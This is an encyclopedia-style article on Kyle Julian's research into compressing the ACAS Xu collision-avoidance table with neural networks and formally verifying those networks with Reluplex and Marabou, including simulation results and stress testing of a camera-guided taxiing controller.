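# Kyle Julian: career and research on verifying neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

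## Career, collaborators and the collision-avoidance problem

Kyle D. Julian is an aeronautics researcher who received a doctorate from Stanford University in 2020 for work on neural networks that guide and control aircraft. Julian's published research centres on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that makes decisions using a very large table of precomputed numbers. Julian trained neural networks to replace the table, then worked with computer scientists on ways to prove how such networks behave. In their review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) count this among the first applications of neural network verification, the field that seeks mathematical guarantees about a network's outputs, and call the early work a catalyst for the field. Julian's doctoral adviser co-wrote the review, so its assessment is not fully independent.

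### Career

Kyle Julian's documented career begins in 2016 at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference. *Policy compression for aircraft collision avoidance systems*, which he wrote as first author with Jessica Lopez, Jeffrey Brush, Michael Owen and Mykel Kochenderfer, presented a way to shrink the decision table by exploiting its symmetries. The method could not make the table small enough without hurting the system's performance.

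The next attempt to shrink the table used neural networks. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, lists Julian as a doctoral candidate in Stanford's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work. Julian and his co-authors thank Neal Suchy, the FAA manager who, according to Katz and colleagues, funded all four variants of ACAS X. The research therefore began with a storage problem in a government programme, and proof became a concern because regulators would have to accept whatever replaced the table.

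By 2019 Julian's research was mainly about proof. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), he and Kochenderfer worked with Shivam Sharma and Jean-Baptiste Jeannin of the University of Michigan to search networks for unsafe advisories. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer studied whole encounters between two aircraft. That paper acknowledges a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship without naming the fellow, but Julian was the only graduate student of the two.

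Julian received a doctorate in 2020, with Kochenderfer as adviser and a thesis titled "Safe and Efficient Aircraft Guidance and Control using Neural Networks", according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Kyle Julian* entry. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) cites the thesis under the same title and year. Joint papers continued to appear after the doctorate, including *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021), which was followed by a journal version in 2023. No readily found public source shows where Julian worked after the doctorate.

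### Collaborators

Kochenderfer brought the collision-avoidance problem, having worked on airspace modelling and collision avoidance at MIT Lincoln Laboratory before joining Stanford. According to the Stanford University profile, that early work led to the ACAS X programme. Kochenderfer directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which studies decision-making under uncertainty. The open-source code for the 2019 study of whole encounters carries the laboratory's name.

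Owen, who was on the technical staff of MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 2018, connected the work to the organisation that builds ACAS X. The laboratory was still developing and testing the system in 2025, according to its *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025).

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill came from automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to settle logical questions. With Julian and Kochenderfer they wrote the 2017 paper on Reluplex, a tool that checks statements about a network's outputs. Guy Katz is not Sydney Katz, the first author of the 2025 review and of the 2021 paper on probabilistic guarantees. Barrett, a research professor of computer science, now directs Stanford's AI safety centre with Kochenderfer and Grace Gao, according to Stanford University's *Our People* page. Jeannin, at Michigan, had already led a formal verification of advisories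 in ACAS X, which covered the system's logic and involved no neural network.

### From rules to a table

Air traffic has several layers of protection. Flight planning keeps aircraft apart in advance, for instance by giving eastbound and westbound flights different altitudes. Controllers then issue instructions, and pilots look out of the window. A collision-avoidance system is the last layer and acts mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. It is carried by one aircraft, the ownship, and tracks another, the intruder. If the danger is great enough, it issues an advisory, which is an instruction to manoeuvre. Engineers usually score such a system by how often near midair collisions (NMACs) occur when it is in use. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same time.

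Large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the aircraft would come too close too soon. If so, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot's response, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that provides enough separation. Katz and colleagues report estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a midair collision about eightfold when one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold when both have it and both pilots comply.

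Real aircraft don't always follow the straight paths and standard responses that TCAS assumes. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory; the review lists the system's fixed assumptions as a factor. TCAS also gives too many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and engineers find it hard to fix because changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

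ACAS X, which the FAA began to support around 2010, replaces the hand-written rules with optimization. Its designers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advisory for every situation before the flight. Kochenderfer told Aerospace America that doing this in advance lets powerful computers on the ground handle the heavy computation and makes the strategy easier to validate.

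The ACAS X family includes ACAS Xa, which advises pilots of large manned aircraft to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu can also advise turns, because many unmanned aircraft climb less well than an airliner. NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried ACAS Xu in flight tests in 2014. Julian's research on ACAS Xu deals with the part that advises turns.

### Seven variables and five advisories

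The turning logic of ACAS Xu reduces an encounter to seven quantities, which Julian and colleagues define in the 2018 paper as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Distance from ownship to intruder (ft) |
| $\theta$ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
| $\psi$ | Heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
| $v_{\text{own}}$ | Speed of the ownship (ft/s) |
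| $v_{\text{int}}$ | Speed of the intruder (ft/s) |
| $\tau$ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (s) |
| $a_{\text{prev}}$ | The previous advisory |

The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above. If $\theta$ is 0° and $\psi$ is 180°, for example, the intruder is dead ahead and flying straight at the ownship. The sixth, $\tau$, is the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically and only horizontal distance protects them. A turn cannot change the vertical part of the encounter, so $\tau$ is the only altitude information needed to choose one. Summarizing altitude this way keeps the number of variables small enough to compute with.

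The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no manoeuvre is needed; weak left and weak right, which are turns at 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, at 3 degrees per second. These rates leave little margin for avoiding a collision. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 200 and 185 ft/s from 10,000 ft apart would meet in 26 seconds, in which time a weak turn would change the ownship's heading by 39° and a strong one by 78°.

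A computer cannot list every real-valued combination of the seven variables, so the designers restrict each variable to a limited set of values. The number of states in the grid is the product of the sizes of these sets. HorizontalCAS, an open-source imitation of an early ACAS Xu that Julian and Kochenderfer released because parts of the real family were not public, uses 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings, 81 values of $\tau$ and 5 previous advisories. That makes 21.8 million states with both speeds held constant. Ten values for each speed would multiply the figure by a hundred. The ACAS Xu table of the 2018 paper covers 120 million states even after heavy thinning, and at over two gigabytes it is too large for the certified computers on existing aircraft.

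### How the scores arise

To fill the table, the designers treat the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ (here the advisories), a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The previous advisory therefore has to be one of the seven variables, because otherwise the model could not penalize a change from "left" to "right" a second later.

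In HorizontalCAS, an ownship under a weak-left advisory turns at 1.5 degrees per second with probability one half, and at 1 or 2 degrees per second with probability one quarter each. The intruder flies straight with probability one half, or turns left or right at 1 degree per second with probability one quarter each. Together these give nine possible next positions for each state and advisory. The rewards are all penalties, with a large one for an NMAC and smaller ones for alerting at all, for reversing, strengthening or weakening an advisory, and for declaring the conflict over while the aircraft are still on a collision course.

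The score of an advisory, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward to expect from issuing it now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the highest score that any advisory has there. The computer starts with every score at zero and applies the Bellman equation over and over:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V(s')\, T(s' \mid s,a)$$

The first term on the right is the immediate reward. The sum adds the values of all possible next states, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight so that the repeated updates converge. Katz and colleagues describe the calculation as a sweep backwards in time, starting from the moment of collision, where the outcome is known, and moving one step earlier with each pass.

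Invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an NMAC subtracts 1,000 points from the score and an alert subtracts 20, with no discounting. If the probability of an NMAC is 0.1 when the system stays silent and 0.01 when it advises a turn, the expected score is −100 for staying silent and −20 − 10 = −30 for the turn, so the system alerts. In a milder encounter, where the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the scores are −10 and −21, so the system stays silent even though a turn would make an NMAC ten times less likely. The designers accept a little extra risk to reduce needless alerts, because crews who receive too many stop trusting them.

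In a simplified vertical example from the 2025 review, the best policy issues no advisory in some states just before a collision, because neither climbing nor descending would help any more and an alert would only add a penalty. When the intruder is still some way off and at nearly the same altitude, the policy may also delay an advisory until it is clearer which aircraft will pass above the other. A table can therefore be optimal under the model and still contain states from which the aircraft collide.

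### Using the table in flight

The rule that turns scores into decisions, the policy, is to take the advisory with the highest score:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q(s,a)$$

In practice the measured state nearly always falls between grid points. Julian and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu table as using the scores of the nearest point, so that the advisory can change abruptly as the intruder crosses from one grid cell to the next. (The 2025 review, describing ACAS X in general, has the system blend the scores of neighbouring points instead.)

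The system also can't determine the state exactly, because its sensors are imperfect. It therefore keeps a set of possible states, each with a weight $b(s^{(i)})$ for how likely it is, and chooses the advisory with the highest weighted score, $\sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$. With several intruders, it computes scores for each and combines them. Both calculations require the scores themselves, so Julian trained networks to reproduce all five instead of using a much smaller table that kept only the best advisory for each state.

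### What the network computes

A neural network of the kind Julian used is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes the encounter variables as inputs and passes them through a series of hidden layers, each made up of nodes. Every node multiplies the values from the layer before by its own weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies the function $\max(0,x)$, known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU. A positive sum passes through unchanged, and a negative one becomes zero. For a whole layer, with the weights in a matrix $W_i$ and the constants in a vector $b_i$, this reads

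$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i x_i + b_i)$$

The last layer has no ReLU and outputs five numbers, one estimated score for each advisory. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to bring the estimates closer to the table's scores.

Without the ReLU, the layers would collapse into a single linear formula, and no linear formula comes close to fitting the ACAS Xu table. The ReLU lets the function bend. For example, two nodes can compute $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, which equals the absolute value of $x$, a V shape made from two straight pieces. A deep network joins a vast number of such pieces into one continuous surface. Within each piece, every node is either on or off and the network is an ordinary linear function, which a computer can analyse exactly. Analysing the whole network is difficult because there can be so many pieces, as $n$ hidden nodes allow up to $2^n$ combinations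 of on and off.

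## Simulation tests of networks that replace the score table

### Why the table had to shrink

The full calculation of the ACAS Xu score table produces hundreds of gigabytes. The designers cut this by a factor of 180 by dropping states where the scores change smoothly, but the remaining 120 million states still hold 600 million scores and take up over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues judged in 2018 that anything under 120 MB would fit existing avionics. A modern computer could hold the whole table, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

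Ordinary file compression would not help, because the system would have to unpack the data into memory before using it. The symmetry method that Julian and colleagues tried in 2016 reduced the table to 493 MB with almost no change in performance. At 173 MB, the smallest size, the compressed table gave a different advisory from the original in 11.6% of states.

Decision trees were the best alternative to a neural network. A decision tree splits the states repeatedly, each time comparing one variable with a threshold, such as whether the intruder is nearer than 5,000 ft, and stores the average scores of each final group. More splits make the tree more accurate but larger. Trees of up to 100 MB had a typical (root-mean-square) error of more than 3 points and picked the wrong advisory in over 6% of states. Julian and colleagues thought these errors could significantly change the system's performance.

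### Training the network to keep the table's choices

The first version of the neural network, also from the 2016 paper, has six hidden layers. Its roughly 600,000 weights and constants occupy 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Training took four days on four graphics processors and went through the table 1,200 times.

Training minimizes a loss function, a formula that turns the network's errors into a penalty. The usual loss, squared error, does not depend on whether an error changes the advisory. In many states the best two scores are close, so a small error can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times the multiplier for the others, because each state has one best advisory and four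 others.

The following example uses invented scores, with multipliers of 8 and 2. Both estimates miss each true score by 0.8 points.

| | Weak left | Strong left | Chosen advisory | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | −30.0 | −31.0 | Weak left | – | – |
| Estimate A | −29.2 | −31.8 | Weak left | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Estimate B | −30.8 | −30.2 | Strong left | 1.28 | 6.40 |

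Estimate A widens the gap between the scores without changing the choice, while estimate B reverses the choice. Both have the same squared error, but the asymmetric loss is five times larger for B, so training pushes the network towards errors like A's.

With the ordinary squared error, the network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%. Over all states, including the many where no turn is necessary, the network's top advisory differed from the table's in about 2%. The network reproduced the ranking of the other advisories less accurately. The 2016 paper found that the top two advisories or their order changed in 23.8% of states. This matters in flight because the system adds up scores over several possible states, so an advisory ranked second in each of them can have the best total.

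### The first test

To see whether these differences affected safety, Julian and colleagues tested the table and the network in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. A statistical model of air traffic generated the encounters and weighted each one by its likelihood.

| Measure | Score table | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an NMAC | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ |
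| Probability of an alert | 0.555 | 0.531 |
| Probability of a reversal | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| Runtime, relative to the table | 1 | 50 |

The network was trained only on the table, yet its NMAC probability was 18% lower than the table's, and it did not alert more often. One setting of the symmetry method also lowered the NMAC probability, to 1.296 × 10⁻⁴, but raised alerts to 65% of encounters.

Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smooth estimates between grid points, where the table's scores jump from one point to the next. In one simulated encounter, the network advised a left turn slightly earlier than the table, which let the ownship pass in front of the intruder. With the table, the ownship turned left too late, switched to a right turn and had an NMAC. Part of the network's advantage may therefore come from how crudely the table was read, and blending the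 scores of neighbouring points might have narrowed the gap.

The simulated encounters also limit the result because they focus on near misses, which is why more than half of them led to an alert. An earlier alert can prevent a collision in these encounters but be a nuisance in ordinary traffic. The 2016 paper calls for further tests on a broader range of encounters.

Runtime was a more immediate obstacle. The system issues a new advisory every second and may have to consider 30 intruders, each with several possible positions, which would require hundreds of network calculations. Julian and colleagues measured 0.6 ms per calculation in 2018, so 500 calculations would take 0.3 seconds on a modern computer, and certified avionics are slower.

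### Forty-five smaller networks

Julian and colleagues first tried to make up for the network's fiftyfold slowdown by pruning it, but this did not speed it up enough. They deleted the 2% of connections with the smallest weights, retrained the rest and repeated. Image-recognition networks can lose 90% of their connections this way without harm, but this network's errors had doubled by the time 60% were gone.

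They then divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation ($\tau$), and trained a separate network on each. Every network has six hidden layers of 45 nodes and about 11,000 parameters. In flight, the system runs only the network that matches the current situation. The 45 networks together take up about as much storage as the single large network, but each calculation is about 50 times smaller, which made them 3% faster than the table.

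The first array of networks was less safe than the table, so Julian and colleagues looked for states where it fitted the table badly. They found a sharp jump in the table's score for "clear of conflict". The designers subtract a penalty from this score when an alert is in progress and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other on straight paths, so that the system does not end the alert too early. Far from the intruder, the score is about zero on one side of the 4,000 ft boundary and −15 or lower on the other. A network is a continuous function, so it can only approximate this jump with a very steep slope, which makes its fit worse elsewhere.

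A simple calculation gives the exact place of the cliff. If the intruder's position relative to the ownship is $(x, y)$ and its relative velocity is $(u, w)$, the time to closest approach and the distance at that time are

$$t = -\frac{xu + yw}{u^2 + w^2}, \qquad d = \sqrt{(x+tu)^2 + (y+tw)^2}$$

For an intruder 10,000 ft ahead and closing head-on at 385 ft/s, $t$ is 26 seconds and $d$ is zero, so the penalty applies. If the intruder's path runs 5,000 ft to one side, $d$ is 5,000 ft and the penalty does not apply. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the system add it back after the network's calculation.

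The asymmetric loss itself caused the remaining trouble. Before ACAS Xu uses the stored scores, it applies online costs, which are adjustments that let designers tune the system without recomputing the table. After a strong turn, one of these costs lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and the weak turns, again to stop alerts from ending early. Suppose that this cost is 2 points in the example above. The table's score for weak left falls from −30 to −32, which is below strong left's −31, so the system chooses strong left. In estimate A, weak left falls only to −31.2, which is still above strong left's −31.8. The loss function had rewarded the network for widening the gap between the two scores, so the adjustment was too small to close it.

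To fix this, Julian and colleagues first applied the online costs to find the best advisory, then used that advisory to decide which errors to penalize more heavily. The network still learned the original scores, but its errors now tended to favor the advisory the whole system would choose.

### The second test

The second test used 10 million encounters and a revised table. The original table had often produced split advisories, in which the system declares an encounter clear and then alerts again. Because the table changed, the results are not directly comparable with those of the first test.

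| Version | NMAC | Alert | Reversal | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| First array | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| Array without the cliff | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| Final array, trained with online costs | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

Each change brought the array closer to the table, and the final version did better than the table on everything except reversals. The difference in NMACs is very small, though. If every encounter counts equally, the probabilities correspond to 1,472 NMACs for the table and 1,451 for the final array. The difference between two independent counts varies by chance by roughly the square root of their sum, here about 54, so a gap of 21 is not good evidence that the final array is safer than the table. The first array's 374 extra NMACs are far outside that range.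 On the same assumptions, the first test's improvement is about 41 events against a chance variation of 21, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

These estimates would change if the two systems faced the same encounters, which seems likely. Only encounters that ended differently under the two systems would then add noise to the comparison. If 1,440 encounters led to an NMAC under both systems, 32 only with the table and 11 only with the network, the chance variation would be about 7, so the gap of 21 would be meaningful. If only 1,000 NMACs were shared, the chance variation would be about 30, and the gap would not be meaningful. Julian and colleagues do not report the overlap. Unequal weights, like those in the first test, would also change the calculation.

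The rise in reversals is much clearer. The system changed the direction of its advice in about 44,000 more encounters than with the table, an increase of 16%. The final array is a fast, compact substitute for the table, with about the same NMAC rate, fewer alerts and more reversals.

### What the published standard uses

The published standard for ACAS Xu, dated December 2020, describes a system that uses tables. The US edition, DO-386, is from the standards body RTCA, and the European edition is from EUROCAE. The scope text for the algorithm volume of EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) states that the volume "does not discuss the process of optimizing the lookup tables". The scope text does not mention neural networks, but it gives manufacturers some freedom over software and hardware as long as the output is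 as intended, so it does not by itself rule out a network in a particular product.

The 2020 text was still in use in 2026. RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026) links it to a standard the FAA signed that February for detect-and-avoid equipment. RTCA (2025) reported that the responsible committee had planned to approve a revision in the first half of 2026. But RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025) record that the FAA's programme office lacked the resources to update the US edition.

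Some accounts do not clearly distinguish the research from the standard. Vincent Bianco writes in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* (2026), without giving a source, that neural networks compress the tables on board. Researchers do still use network compression as an example. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a proposed engineering framework for AI to a collision-avoidance system of this kind.

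### Wildfires and taxiing aircraft

Julian also used simulation to train networks for tasks that had no table to copy. In *Distributed Wildfire Surveillance with Autonomous Aircraft using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Julian and Kochenderfer trained a network by trial and error to steer small unmanned aircraft around a growing fire. The network raised or lowered an aircraft's bank angle by 5 degrees ten times a second. One version relied on what the aircraft could see at that moment, and another on a shared map of earlier sightings. With two aircraft and a round fire, these versions scored about 3,141 and 3,154 points for discovering newly burning ground, against 2,726 for a conventional planner that had the true fire map. Both networks did poorly on fires with an open outline until their training included such shapes. In *Image-based Guidance of Autonomous Aircraft for Wildfire Surveillance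 and Prediction* (2018), Julian and Kochenderfer added camera images with 10% of the observations altered at random, and compared two ways of filtering out the errors. In 20 simulations per controller, the networks beat three simpler methods with either filter. When the error rate rose, the aircraft saw less of the fire if the filter only updated a map, but not if it also predicted the fire's growth.

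In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a network to keep a simulated Cessna on a taxiway using pictures from a wing camera. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would push it more than 10 metres off the centreline. At each step, the search program chose the size and direction of a disturbance, and they used Marabou, a tool for proving statements about networks, to find which pixel changes within that limit would move the rudder most. This meant the search had to explore only one number per step instead of 128 pixels. When the program could choose only between the strongest push to either side, it found no failure with pixel changes of up to 2.7% of the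 brightness range, but at 2.8% the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 steps. Random disturbances of up to 3.5% never moved it more than 5 metres. The failures happened because the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes.

### Why simulation cannot rule out a rare failure

The 400 good taxi runs did not reveal the weakness between the dashes. A directed search is more likely than random testing to find such a fault, but it can still miss one by checking the wrong places. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) makes the same point about another taxiing network, which stayed on the runway in simulations from all nine starting positions. Those runs are evidence that the network is safe, but they did not test any other path.

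Larger samples reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. If a failure has probability $p$ in each encounter, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. This is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 10 million encounters without a failure would be compatible with a rate of 3 in 10 million. A fault that appears once in 100 million encounters would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. These figures assume that real encounters resemble the simulated ones. If real traffic brings aircraft into a faulty region more often, the failure rate will be higher than the simulation suggests.

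The second test is also limited because a network can have a better average than the table and still be faulty. Some NMACs occur with any system, and a network that prevents 50 of those that occur with the table but causes 30 new ones will have fewer in total. Julian and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that simulating millions of states could not guarantee correct behaviour in all the others. They proposed using Reluplex to prove statements about whole ranges of inputs, for example that a network always alerts when an intruder is close.

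## Proofs about single network outputs

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved statements about whole ranges of inputs to the 45 small ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 hidden nodes, while dedicated tools at the time could handle only 10 to 20. The paper does not list the individual contributions of Julian and his four coauthors.

### Why the proofs are hard

To prove a property with a solver such as Reluplex, engineers use the solver to search for a counterexample. For example, to show that a network always alerts when an intruder is close, they search for an input with a close intruder and no alert. If the solver returns SAT, such an input exists, and the solver provides it. If it returns UNSAT, there is no such input, so the property holds.

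The question is easy to answer once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, but 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), far too many to check one by one.

Guy Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would do the same for thousands of other famous hard problems. No such method is known. Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make them all true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with the three terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

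$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

This gives 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds the results for all $n$ clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the total can reach $n$.

The inputs also have to stay close to 0 or 1. The paper's formula for this does not work, because it also allows 0.5. Requiring $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ to be zero fixes the step, since for inputs between 0 and 1 the expression is zero only at 0 and 1. The result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be manageable.

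### How Reluplex works

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical statements about, for instance, real numbers. One part of the program chooses between the alternatives in "either-or" statements, and another part checks whether the choices are consistent with arithmetic. A general SMT solver treats each ReLU as an "either-or" statement, so it may have to try every combination of on and off.

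Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear equations whose variables have upper and lower bounds. Simplex gives every variable a trial value. Each equation expresses one variable, on the left, in terms of others on the right. The solver can change a right-hand variable directly and recalculate the left-hand ones, a step called an update. To change a left-hand variable, it first rewrites the equations to swap that variable with one on the right, a step called a pivot. If a left-hand variable is out of bounds and no right-hand variable can move in a direction that would bring it closer to its bounds, the equations have no solution within the bounds.

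Reluplex extends this procedure to handle ReLUs. It represents each hidden node by two variables, $b$ for the ReLU's input and $f$ for its output. The pair should satisfy $f = \max(0,b)$, but Reluplex lets it violate this equation temporarily, just as simplex lets variables go out of bounds. The solver first repairs the bounds, then picks a pair that violates the equation and changes one of its two variables. If this change breaks another constraint, the solver repairs that too. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the node on and one with the node off, only after it has repaired the same pair five times.

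The paper's example is a network with two hidden nodes that computes $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The task is to find an input $x$ between 0 and 1 that gives an output $y$ between 0.5 and 1. The equations are $b_1 = x$, $b_2 = -x$ and $y = f_1 + f_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the hidden nodes' values before the $\max$ is applied and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their values after. Reluplex adds a variable to each equation to measure the gap between its two sides, and every gap must end at zero.

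| Step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| Raise $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $y \neq f_1 + f_2$ |
| Raise $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $f_1 \neq \max(0,b_1)$ |
| Raise $b_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_1 \neq x$ |
| Raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_2 \neq -x$ |
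| Lower $b_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

Reluplex changes $f_1$, $x$ and $b_2$ by closing a gap, so each change requires a pivot. It returns SAT with the input 0.5. Trying every combination of ReLUs being on or off could have meant solving four separate problems, but Reluplex never had to split the problem into cases.

Now suppose the input must lie between 0 and 0.4. Then $b_1$ is at most 0.4, and so is $f_1$. Since $b_2$ is never positive, $f_2$ is zero. The output therefore cannot exceed 0.4, and the answer is UNSAT. Reluplex tightens bounds in this way throughout its search. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the nodes often determined the state of all the others.

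### The 2017 tests

Guy Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers. They ran eight simple queries about two of the networks, each asking whether an output could reach a certain value, and allowed four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three in a second each, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison does not cover proofs that no solution exists.

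The group then tested ten properties. In this paper the lowest score marks the best advisory, whereas in the compression paper the highest does.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Holds on 1, violated on 35 | 23.0 |
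| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
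| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | Holds | 27.7 |
| 10 | Distant intruder after strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

The hours are totals over all the networks tested and leave out the timeouts. Together they come to about ten days of computing.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a fault in the network, which disagreed at that input with the score table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the group planned to retrain the network.

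Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the group judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample shows only that a network violates a specification, and engineers still have to decide which of them is wrong. If they accept the behaviour only after seeing the result, the test is weaker evidence of safety than if they had settled the requirement beforehand.

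A proof can also cover situations where the network's advice makes little difference. Property 3 applies to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away, with both aircraft flying at 960 ft/s or more and almost head-on. They would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn in that time would move the ownship only about 25 ft sideways. The proof shows that the network does not output "clear of conflict" at the last moment, but not that it alerted early enough to prevent the collision.

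### Small changes to the input

The group also tested local robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the advisory. A network is $\delta$-locally robust at an input $x$ if it gives the same advisory for every input $x'$ whose variables each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\delta$ ($\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta$).

Guy Katz and colleagues tested one network at five arbitrary input points, using five values of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three points the network was robust for all five values. At the other two it was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Larger values took much longer to check. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

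A network can fail a robustness test without being faulty, because the advisory has to change somewhere and the test will fail at any point close enough to that boundary. Engineers therefore need to choose an acceptable $\delta$ for each point. The group also defined a global version of the test, which compares two copies of the network over all inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the group could prove global robustness only for small networks.

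### Marabou and later joint work

In their next papers, Julian and the group looked for ways to make such proofs practical on larger networks. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) recommended designing networks to make proofs easier. They had found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for the solver than networks with a few wide ones. Dividing ACAS Xu into 45 networks also helped, although its developers had done that because of hardware limits.

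Julian also co-authored the 2019 paper on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the tool began as a from-scratch implementation of the Reluplex procedure.

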